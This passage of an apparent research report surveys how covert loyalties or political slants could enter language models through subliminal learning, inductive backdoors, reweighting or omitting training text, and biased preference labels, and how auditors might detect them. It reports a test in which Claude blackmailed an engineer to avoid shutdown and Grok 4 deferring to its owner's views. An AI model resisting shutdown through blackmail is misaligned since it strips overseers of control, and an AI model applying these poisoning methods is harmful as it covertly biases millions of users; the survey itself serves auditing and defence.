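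Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed mainly between models that shared starting weights. *Phantom Transfer* reports that the effect fell almost to zero when a Qwen model trained on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They saw it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the failure to their settings. With a better learning rate and far more data, full fine-tuning also passed on the trait, but it took hundreds of thousands of examples, and repeating a small set many times was a poor substitute for new ones. This helps auditors somewhat, since 500,000 number lists are harder to overlook than 250 documents.

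### Facts that add up

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on readable facts about Hitler, each harmless on its own, and the model adopted a Hitler persona. "Inductive backdoor" is their term for a hidden condition that a model learns by generalising, without having seen the trigger and the response together in training.

A fact that is true of one person in five barely helps an auditor work out whom the dataset describes. But fifteen such facts, if independent, would all be true of only about one person in 30 billion. A model trained on all fifteen could therefore identify someone whom no single example identifies. Searching a phrase index could also miss an inductive backdoor, because the backdoor's trigger might not appear anywhere in the corpus.

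Facts like these are still readable, so an auditor who knows where they lead can recognise them. *Phantom Transfer* tests detection on two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, the Hitler facts and a set about Israeli dishes. A fully briefed language model caught every poisoned example in both, while checking word frequencies exposed only the Hitler facts. An auditor without a briefing could give a language model batches of examples and ask whether together they describe anyone on a list of likely principals, though this was not part of these tests.

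Defenders can be fully briefed on an attack and still fail to stop it. In *Phantom Transfer*'s main experiments, models from several families came to favour a chosen person, country or religion, and none of the 11 data-level defences tested reliably prevented this.

### How unrelated text can carry a trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the number effect to a single change in the model's internal activity. They ran the same prompts with and without the instruction to love an animal and averaged the difference:

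v = average over prompts x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

Here h is the model's internal activity, and v is a steering vector, a fixed shift that researchers can add to that activity. The shift makes the teacher praise cats, for example, and slightly changes which numbers it writes. Learning a similar shift can help a student predict those numbers, and the student then starts praising cats too.

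The experiments support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, students trained on the teacher's numbers showed almost none of the trait. Students did acquire the trait when the teacher had the shift but no instruction. Undoing the learned shift in a student removed more than half of the effect, so the shift explains much of the behaviour but not all.

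This would explain why the teacher and student usually need the same base model. Two models may both represent cats, but those representations have different side effects on which numbers the models choose. Adding a Qwen model's steering vector for a trait helped it predict the numbers its own biased copies had written. An OLMo model got worse at predicting Qwen's numbers when given OLMo's vector for the same trait.

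The most useful result for an auditor is that some traits did not transfer. For four of the 16 animals, steering vectors could not shift the model's stated preference at all, and none of those four preferences transferred through the numbers. An auditor could test which principals a model can be steered to favour, and concentrate on those.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a broader explanation, which also covers ordinary text. They start from a regularity in language models' probabilities. For an instruction s, a prompt p and a response r,

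log Pr(r | s, p) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩

The left side measures how much more likely the instruction makes the response. On the right, v is a list of numbers representing the instruction, and ψ(p, r) is a list representing the example. The angle brackets mean that matching entries in the two lists are multiplied and the products added, as in the influence function. A positive total means the example leans slightly towards the behaviour the instruction asks for.

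Training moves the model roughly in the direction of the sum of all the examples' lists. Suppose each of 10,000 examples leans towards a behaviour by 0.01, and their other effects point in random directions and largely cancel. The leanings add up to 100, even if no single example mentions the behaviour.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this with subsets of ordinary preference data. Models trained on the subsets developed particular preferences, took on an evil persona, or answered in a language absent from the data. Unlike most of the number results, the effects carried over to models from other families, possibly because many models share the associations of ordinary sentences, while a list of numbers reflects the quirks of the model that wrote it.

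### One example or the whole dataset

If poisoned and clean examples are statistically almost alike, no detector can separate them one at a time, however intelligent it is. For any detector that judges single examples,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart poisoned and clean examples are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the best possible score for an example has a standard deviation of 1, and poisoned examples average 0.02 higher than clean ones, TV is about 0.008. So a detector that flags half of the clean examples can flag at most 50.8% of the poisoned ones.

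An average over many examples is much more informative, because random differences average out as the sample grows while the 0.02 remains. The table shows how many standard errors the average would rise above normal, assuming the auditor knows the normal average from a very large clean collection. A rise of less than about 2 standard errors could easily be chance.

| Examples averaged | All poisoned | 10% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
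|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

So an auditor could be confident that a set of 100,000 examples is biased without being able to identify a single biased one. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, likewise conclude that audits have to consider aggregate effects. But the auditor needs a score that responds to the right trait, and does not know what that trait is.

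Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to get the trait from the dataset itself. If a teacher with a hidden instruction s* wrote the answers, the average error in predicting them under another instruction s is

L(s) = H + D(s*, s)

H is the randomness in the teacher's answers, which stays the same whichever instruction the auditor tries. D measures how much the model's predictions under s differ from its predictions under s*, and it is zero only when the two match. The true instruction therefore predicts the data best. An auditor with unlimited data and the teacher's base model could in theory find it by trying every possible instruction.

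Nobody can try every possible instruction, so Hu, Koyejo and Potts replace the instruction with a set of adjustable numbers and tune them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. They ask the model to put these numbers into words, then keep and extend the sentences that predict the data best. On number lists generated by teacher models with a favorite animal, 18 of 20 runs produced an instruction that named the right animal. When they instead showed a language model some of the examples and had it propose and refine instructions, it named the animal in none of 20 runs.

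The method also worked on real preference data. The team chose sets of 25,000 pairs from 740,000 to encourage either flattery or malice. For almost all of the five models they tried, at least one of three runs recovered a description that usually let an AI auditor guess the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, the descriptions were nearly always generic.

They also mixed the biased numbers with unrelated ones. The method began to identify the animal at about the same concentration of biased numbers that led students to prefer it, which is the best result an auditor could reasonably expect.

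The method did much worse when the researchers had biased the teacher with a steering vector instead of an instruction, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. This matters because a loyal model's bias would probably be in its weights, not in a written instruction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports roughly the reverse pattern for gradients, the measure behind most data attribution. Gradients partly revealed the bias of steered teachers but failed entirely on data from instructed ones, so an auditor would want to try both methods.

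Hu, Koyejo and Potts also warn that the recovered text may describe only the most obvious features of a dataset and can include invented details. One description of flattery included unrelated text about carbohydrates. In a real post-training set, the most obvious feature would probably be something like a preference for detailed, well-organised answers, so the description might omit a mild bias towards one politician.

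### What auditors can still do

A record of which model wrote each synthetic example would help, because auditors could test each source separately. Suppose one source supplied 100,000 of a million examples, and all 100,000 are biased. In the table above, averaging over the whole million gives a difference of 2.0 standard errors, while testing that source separately gives 6.3. The record should include the instructions that the writing model received, because the teachers in most of these experiments were ordinary models with a few added sentences of instructions, and an auditor would have learned nothing from a model's name alone.

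Olmo 3's documentation shows that a developer can name the models used to produce much of its training data. But none of these experiments tested whether such records would help auditors find a hidden trait. Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing, including records of where data came from, significantly underdeveloped.

Auditors should be most suspicious of text written by a model related to the one being trained. The evidence for this is fairly good, at least for number lists. The rule is awkward for a developer that uses its own models to write training data for their successors, which is the situation Forethought worries about most.

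Aden-Ali and colleagues' results show that text from an unrelated model is not automatically safe. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Madl trained student models to imitate a teacher's probabilities for each next word, but excluded the name of a favoured company from the training signal. The students' probability for the name still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times its starting level, because related words carried the preference. This effect did not depend on shared starting weights.

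Another option is to have a trusted model answer the same prompts and compare the two sets of answers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compared a model's internal activity on biased and clean number lists and found no trace of the favoured animal. Madl had more success with a small network that recognises digits. Comparing the student's first training step with the direction in which the teacher's weights had moved predicted almost perfectly whether the trait would transfer. That test requires the teacher and its starting weights, and Madl found no reliable equivalent for language models.

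An auditor could also train one copy of the model on the suspect data and another on the clean answers, then compare how they behave. Researchers routinely do this as a control. This is affordable for a post-training dataset, but repeating a commercial pretraining run would be extremely expensive.

Finally, auditors can test the finished model, where hidden favouritism may be easier to detect than in the data. *Phantom Transfer* reports that an AI judge reading answers to direct questions flagged 100% of evaluations of models with unconditional favouritism as suspicious. It also flagged 30% of evaluations of a clean model, so a suspicious result would need further checking. Petri, the automated auditor, barely distinguished the two kinds of model. Direct questions were much less effective when the favouritism depended on a condition.

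Test conditions can change the result. When Nief and colleagues trained a student model with Qwen's standard system prompt and then removed the prompt, the model's preference for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. An auditor should therefore test a model with both the system prompts the developer used in training and those its customers will use.

Auditors who can see the model's probabilities should check them as well as its answers. The LessWrong post describes a student model whose answers showed almost no fondness for cats during the first thousand training steps, while the probability it gave to the word "cat" was already rising steadily.

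### Is a favourable sentiment a loyalty?

A sceptic could reply that a model whose favourite animal is the wolf is very different from one that works for a president. Most of these experiments measure a stated preference. A loyal model must also judge when and how to act, and Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to teach even a narrow loyalty.

Blank and colleagues' results support the sceptic. Instructions that a single steering vector could not reproduce did not transfer through the numbers, and a policy with many conditions seems much harder than a liking for cats to reduce to one fixed shift.

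But some evidence suggests that more than simple preferences can transfer. In one of Madl's experiments, a student model acquired about 63% of its teacher's tendency to agree with users' false claims, although the training signal excluded the words that expressed agreement or correction. Four kinds of audit failed to detect the tendency in two model families. Agreeing with false claims is much simpler than serving a principal, but it depends on the situation, as a loyalty would.

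A trait that a model learns on one subject can also spread to others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that flattery taught on one subject appeared at about the same rate on others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which a quirk trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model. A favourable view of a politician might likewise spread from direct questions about the politician to policy summaries and hiring advice.

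On present evidence, the sceptic is probably right about general loyalties. The sceptic's reply is much weaker against a political slant. A slant is a favourable sentiment, and that alone could do harm in an assistant with millions of users. A narrow loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's lies somewhere between the two, and none of these experiments tried to pass one on through harmless-looking text.

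## Can choosing, omitting and weighting ordinary text make a model partisan?

A developer that wants its model to favour a party may not need to plant any text. The web already contains sincere praise and criticism of any sizeable party, and the developer decides how much of each to train the model on.

### Ten copies of a party newspaper

Pretraining reduces a weighted sum of losses, one for each source of text:

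L(θ) = Σₖ wₖ Lₖ(θ)

Lₖ(θ) is the model's average loss on source k, and wₖ is that source's mixture weight. If the source makes up a share sₖ of the collected tokens and the developer uses it rₖ times, then

wₖ = rₖsₖ / Σⱼ rⱼsⱼ

If a party newspaper supplies 0.1% of the tokens in a dataset, and the developer repeats it ten times while using everything else once, its share of the tokens used in training rises to 1.0 / (1.0 + 99.9), or about 1%.

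That is still a small share of the tokens, but the model learns about the party mostly from text about the party. Suppose the newspaper supplies all the favourable coverage, and critical coverage elsewhere makes up 0.4% of the tokens.

| Corpus | Favourable text | Critical text | Favourable share of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.1% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Newspaper repeated ten times | 1.0% | 0.4% | 71% |
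| Nine-tenths of the criticism left out | 0.1% | 0.04% | 71% |

Leaving out nine-tenths of the criticism shifts the balance of coverage exactly as much as repeating the newspaper ten times. If a is the favourable share of the coverage and q is the probability the model gives to a favourable continuation, the loss is −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q = a. So after either change, a base model that had learned the coverage perfectly would continue a neutral opening favourably 71% of the time, up from 20%. Real models won't match this so closely, because they also generalise from other subjects, a tenth copy probably affects them less than a new article, and post-training changes their answers again.

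Neither method puts a strange document in the corpus. Training software can read one stored copy ten times, so the repetition may appear only in a settings file. Ten is also not far above the seven times that Olmo 3's developers used their best pages. The omission removes 0.36% of the tokens and leaves an auditor nothing to search for.

Ordinary text can make a model partisan. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) examined how the politics of pretraining data affected models' positions on social and economic questions, and how well those models detected hate speech and misinformation. Models with different leanings could apply different standards to hate speech against different targets and to misinformation from different news sources. The data responsible was non-toxic text that contained a range of opinions in slightly unequal amounts.

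### State media that nobody planted

Governments can change the mix of training text without access to an AI company. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from the web, for Chinese state-coordinated text. They compared it with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, software split every document into five-word sequences and counted a match when the overlap with a state article passed a set threshold.

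About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. As with the party newspaper, a source that makes up little of a corpus can still supply much of its text on one subject.

To test the effect, the team further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. No change would have given 50%. The other two sets also raised the figure, but by less. The original model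 called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy.

The evidence on commercial models is weaker, because nobody outside the companies can alter their training data. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with both translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time in a similar test on questions unrelated to China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the national language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues accept that each result could have another explanation, but argue that state influence on training data best explains them all. They believe this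 influence has so far been unintentional.

Omission has also happened without anyone planning it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a widely used set of filtered web crawls. The paper counts editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with government-controlled outlets. Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures use the outlets' 2025 classifications for every year. With 2022 classifications, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

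State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the shares gives a rise from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all pages for controlled outlets, and a fall from 0.22% to about 0.013% for independent ones. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since 2024 to publishers that told crawlers not to collect their pages, which independent outlets did far more often. A developer who now uses the English web unfiltered gets roughly the same share of government-controlled news as in 2013, but very little public broadcasting to balance it.

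State media's share is much larger in smaller languages. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual crawl, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets.

An auditor who counts pages by website will miss much of this text. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news site, because other sites copy the wording. Li and colleagues counted by website and found that state media made up 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, about an eighth of the share that text matching found in a different corpus.

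### The political balance of open corpora

Some political imbalance in a training corpus seems to be normal, though a party's supporters might suspect the developer of bias if the corpus contained more text from the other side. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

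| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The post-training data for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning has less political content than the web text. But the political content it does have is more lopsided, even before accounting for any bias among raters.

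The team also measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, in both the data and the models. The two correlated at 0.88 on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation rests on eight points and the four pretraining corpora correlated with one another at 0.96. A model's stances would therefore probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the correlation does not establish a cause.

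An auditor can still use the table as a baseline. A ratio of 2 in a new English corpus would be unremarkable, but the same ratio in the opposite direction would need an explanation.

### What happens when developers change the mix

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained whole models on different mixes of text, which Waight and colleagues could not afford to do. Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI to find out whether a model trained on many stories of treacherous machines becomes more likely to act like one.

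They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first had the ordinary mix. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, and filled the gap with other documents from the corpus. The other two had the ordinary mix plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. They then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can secretly make it serve the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

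| Training mix | Dilemmas covered by the synthetic documents | Dilemmas left out of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence here that omission alone can change a model's values, since nobody added any text. But it comes from a single training run, and the filter removed far more text than a developer would need to delete to protect one politician. Adding stories of good behaviour had a larger effect than adding stories of bad behaviour. The bad stories did not change the model's choices on dilemmas they did not cover, and after post-training that model behaved slightly better than the ordinary one. The benefit of the good stories lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model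 chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model.

Timing mattered too, as Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments had suggested. The team got most of the benefit by adding 500 million tokens of good stories in the last 1% of base training, a tenth of the synthetic text used in the full run.

Anthropic uses similar methods on commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude on stories about admirable AI systems and on synthetic documents about its constitution, which is Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories did not mention blackmail, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. These documents were written for the training, so the result is stronger evidence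 of what a model can learn from general descriptions than of what it can learn from a selection of existing text.

### Why the effect often stays narrow

Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model can learn to behave well on a test without improving much elsewhere. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test cut bad behaviour there to about 3% in the best version, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data, but broader audits showed much less improvement. A dataset of 3 million tokens in which Claude advised users on their own ethical problems worked as well on the test and better elsewhere.

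*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found more severe limits. The team invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit always pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team repeated the experiment, but changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the charter and profit conflicted and the more profitable ship was the right answer. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

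The documents also had a weak effect on compliance with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. For two such rules, they raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Most of the gain in the smaller model disappeared when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those rules with general descriptions.

These results suggest that a tilted pretraining mix is a poor way to create a secret loyalty. Newspaper articles express opinions about a party but don't show an assistant when to act for it or when to hold back, and honest post-training could override whatever they teach. A political slant is much more plausible, because the model only has to adopt the articles' opinions, and a developer who wanted the slant would not train it away. For an auditor, the 164 examples are another reason to start with the small final datasets, and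 the model's unchanged endorsement of the charter is a reason not to rely on what a model says it supports.

### China's rules on training data

China publishes rules on the political selection of training data. The current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It supports the registration and testing of AI services that can shape public opinion.

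Providers must sample every source before and after collecting from it, and may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard lists 29 kinds of such content. Many would be familiar anywhere, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and promotion of terrorism. Others are political, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Providers that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

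| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People read training data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Software scans training data | 10% of the total | 98% acceptable |
| People or software check the model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

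Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The questions that a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroes, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive subject.

The 5% rule can remove much more than the banned content. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles contain banned content, the provider loses the other 94% as well, including football reports and criticism of local officials. A sample of 4,000 items is large enough to measure bulk content, since an observed rate of 4% is accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. It would be nearly useless for finding planted documents, because a sample that size from the example corpus has about a 0.4% chance of containing even one of the 250, and one bad item would not fail the test. The standard also includes a separate instruction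 to check models for backdoors, but it sets no pass mark.

It is uncertain how strictly providers follow these requirements. The introduction to the English translation questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) quotes the internet regulator as saying that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot have tightened their review of training data and output. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) describes an official source of approved text, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, which is meant to improve models' Chinese and keep out suspect material. According to China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, eleven major state media organisations had set up AI content studios or helped build models by mid-2024.

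The resulting models reflect official positions. Waight and colleagues describe the answers of DeepSeek's R1 as closely aligned with the Chinese government's preferences. But the rules cover the corpus, the human labelling and the finished model's answers, so we can't tell from a model's answers how much the choice of corpus contributed.

This control is declared, unlike a secret loyalty. Anyone can read the list of banned content and test a Chinese model against it. Users may still not know about the control if a foreign company builds a product on a Chinese model without telling its customers, or if another developer trains on the model's answers. A developer could also use the public rules to hide a private purpose. For example, the standard counts defamation as unacceptable content, so a developer could cite it when deleting criticism of its own chief executive.

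### Grok 4 and its owner

In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 favoured the opinions of the company's owner, Elon Musk, though xAI had not declared this and said it was unintentional. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that the model, released days earlier, sometimes looked up Musk's position before giving its own. Users had asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) recorded that its visible reasoning included the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". One user found that every post it cited was Musk's.

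The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. xAI gave a similar explanation, which Willison reproduced. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was Grok 4 from xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the system prompt, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported the fix on 15 July.

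If xAI's account is right, a search of the training data for instructions to obey Musk would have found nothing. The model would have needed only two ordinary facts, who made it and who owns that company, and a tendency to treat an employer's view as its own. An auditor would have caught the behaviour more easily by asking the model contentious questions and reading the searches it ran.

The episode also shows how little a model's behaviour reveals about its developer's intent. Musk had openly tried to make Grok challenge what he considers "woke" orthodoxy, so suspicious observers could point to a motive. A company that had wanted this deference could have given the same explanation and made the same fix. A new system prompt changes the model's instructions but not its weights, so whatever inclined the model to defer to its owner may still be there.

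### How to audit the selection

An auditor looking for biased selection should first compare the training mix with a reference corpus. Dividing each source's share of the mix by its share of the reference gives 10 for the party newspaper. To interpret that ratio, the auditor needs the ratios for similar newspapers. If those are also near 10, the developer probably favored newspapers in general, but if they are near 2, the developer should explain why it favored the party newspaper so much more than the others.

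Auditors should probably compare the training data with both the raw crawl from the same months and an older crawl. The first comparison isolates the developer's own decisions, but it makes the near-absence of independent public broadcasters look normal. The second would reveal that gap, but not who caused it.

Selection has to move the average stance of a corpus in order to work, and an auditor can easily measure that average by counting stances by topic. Ceron and colleagues score an issue as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. The same count works for a party or a company. With 400 documents about the party from each corpus, the standard error on the favourable share is about two percentage points, so a move from 20% to 71% would be unmistakable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a move from 20% to 25%, the auditor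 would need about 1,100 documents from each. By comparison, finding one of 250 planted documents by random reading took 3.1 million documents.

The sample has to reflect how often training used each document, or the count will miss the ten repetitions. The labelling software also makes more mistakes on one political side than the other. Ceron and colleagues' classifier found 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones. Running the same classifier on both corpora cancels most of this error if they contain similar kinds of articles.

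To find omissions, the auditor needs the discarded documents and the code that discarded them. If a filter drops 90% of critical articles about one party and 40% of comparable articles about its rival, the auditor can look for the rule responsible. A more direct test is to swap the parties' names in the same article and run the filter again. The auditor may not need the developer to supply discarded web text, because Common Crawl's archive is public and anyone with the filter code can rerun the filter on it. Licensed books and private collections can't be checked this way, and a developer could leave embarrassing files out of the discards it hands over.

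None of this shows that the tilt affected the model. To test that, the auditor can train small models on the suspect mix and on a corrected one, then compare their answers. Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time, or $60,000 at $3 an hour. Adding a billion tokens to an existing model should take only about 36 hours, or roughly $110, if cost rises in proportion to tokens. The auditor could afford many such runs, which would help separate a real effect from chance. But a small model can fail to show an effect that a larger one would. When Baines and colleagues tried their charter documents on a model with 4 billion parameters, its behaviour did not change at any dose.

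The hardest part is telling bias from honest filtering. State-controlled outlets often publish clean, well-edited text with no paywall, so a filter with no political criteria may keep their text and drop their critics'. A well-meant political filter can look even more biased. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model, describes extra filtering of Russian-language text on certain topics. The developers argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights, so the surviving text reflects a single state-approved view. Their argument is reasonable and they disclosed the filtering, but compared with the raw Russian web, their corpus would still look as if somebody had removed a government's side of the story.

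An auditor can at least ask the developer for the reason behind each rule and check whether the developer applied it to every source. If the developer repeated the party newspaper ten times because of its quality, it should have repeated other newspapers with the same quality score ten times too. A developer that fails this test has favoured somebody, perhaps by accident. One that passes may still have chosen its definition of quality because it knew which newspaper would score highest, and the corpus would not show this. Any evidence would be in the developer's messages and in the data mixes it tried and rejected.

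## Can preference labels and reward models hide favouritism?

Selection continues in post-training, where a person or an AI model decides which of two answers is better. A developer that wants its model to favour Acme could slightly bias those decisions without changing any documents.

### From a label to a habit

A reward model learns to give every answer a score, r, that fits the raters' choices. The usual formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is

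P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 point gives the leader 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible.

Suppose the raters add a bonus of 0.2 to any answer that favours Acme. Between two equally good answers, they pick the favourable one 55% of the time. If the other answer is better by one point, the chance that they pick the favourable one rises only from 27% to 31%. Raters still reject most bad answers that favour Acme, so someone checking labels one at a time would see nothing odd.

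The later training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that reinforcement learning approximates:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The ∝ sign means "proportional to", and β sets how strongly training follows the reward instead of keeping the model as it was. A bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a favourable answer by e^(0.2β). If half of the model's answers favoured Acme before training, 55% will afterwards with β = 1, 73% with β = 5 and 88% with β = 10. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a small bias in the labels as harmless.

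### How many labels reveal the bonus

The simplest test is to collect comparisons between equally good answers, only one of which favours Acme, and count how often that answer won. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 55%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about 780 of these comparisons, of which the bonus would have changed about 39. If one label in a thousand concerns Acme, the auditor needs a dataset of about 780,000 labels.

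Olmo 3's 200,000 preference pairs would include about 200 relevant ones, which gives only a 29% chance of detecting favouritism. An auditor who doesn't know the principal needs even more relevant pairs. Testing 25 candidates without raising the overall risk of a false alarm takes about 1,540 relevant pairs for each.

But the reward model has to learn the bonus from the same labels. With 200 relevant comparisons, the standard error on an estimated bonus is about 0.14, so a reward model might easily learn 0.06 or 0.34 instead of 0.2. A developer who wanted a dependable result would need more labels about Acme or a stronger bias, and either would be easier to detect. For the same reason, labels nobody has tampered with will probably give some companies a small bonus by chance.

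### Early poisoning studies

The first studies of poisoned preferences tested much larger biases. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) corrupted labels meant to teach Llama 2 models to avoid harm. With 0.5% of the labels corrupted (212 labels), the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers fell from 75% to 44% when a trigger was present. Implanting the backdoor in the final model required corrupting about 5% of the labels. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary prompts remained stable even with 10% corrupted, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the attack.

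In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to favouritism, trying to make models mention six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, in a chosen tone. On one dataset, a clean reward model preferred answers favourable to the target over the original good answers in 30.5% of comparisons. After the researchers added poisoned pairs equal to 4.6% of the dataset, the figure rose to 95.2%. This increase corresponds to a bonus of about 3.8, nineteen times as large as Acme's.

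After three rounds of training against these reward models, at least 95% of the final models' answers were positive about the target, for all six targets. Hostility was harder to teach. Overall, 18 of 24 attempts succeeded across two datasets and both tones.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues found even more varied results in *PoisonBench* (2024). They poisoned 3% of a dataset to make 22 models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration after a trigger. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point in one model to 82 in another, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. One Llama 2 model mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more. A developer could hardly predict whether biased labels would work on its own model, so it would probably have to test the result, which could leave records.

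### Swapping the principal's name

A reward model is easier to test than the preference labels it was trained on. The labels cover only the comparisons that raters made, and each one records a single choice. An auditor who can query the reward model can choose the questions and get a score for every answer.

In the basic test, the auditor takes a request and an answer about Acme, replaces Acme with a comparable company in both, and subtracts the reward model's score for one version from its score for the other. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1, about 200 swaps give an 80% chance of detecting a bonus of 0.2, compared with the 780,000 labels needed for the same chance.

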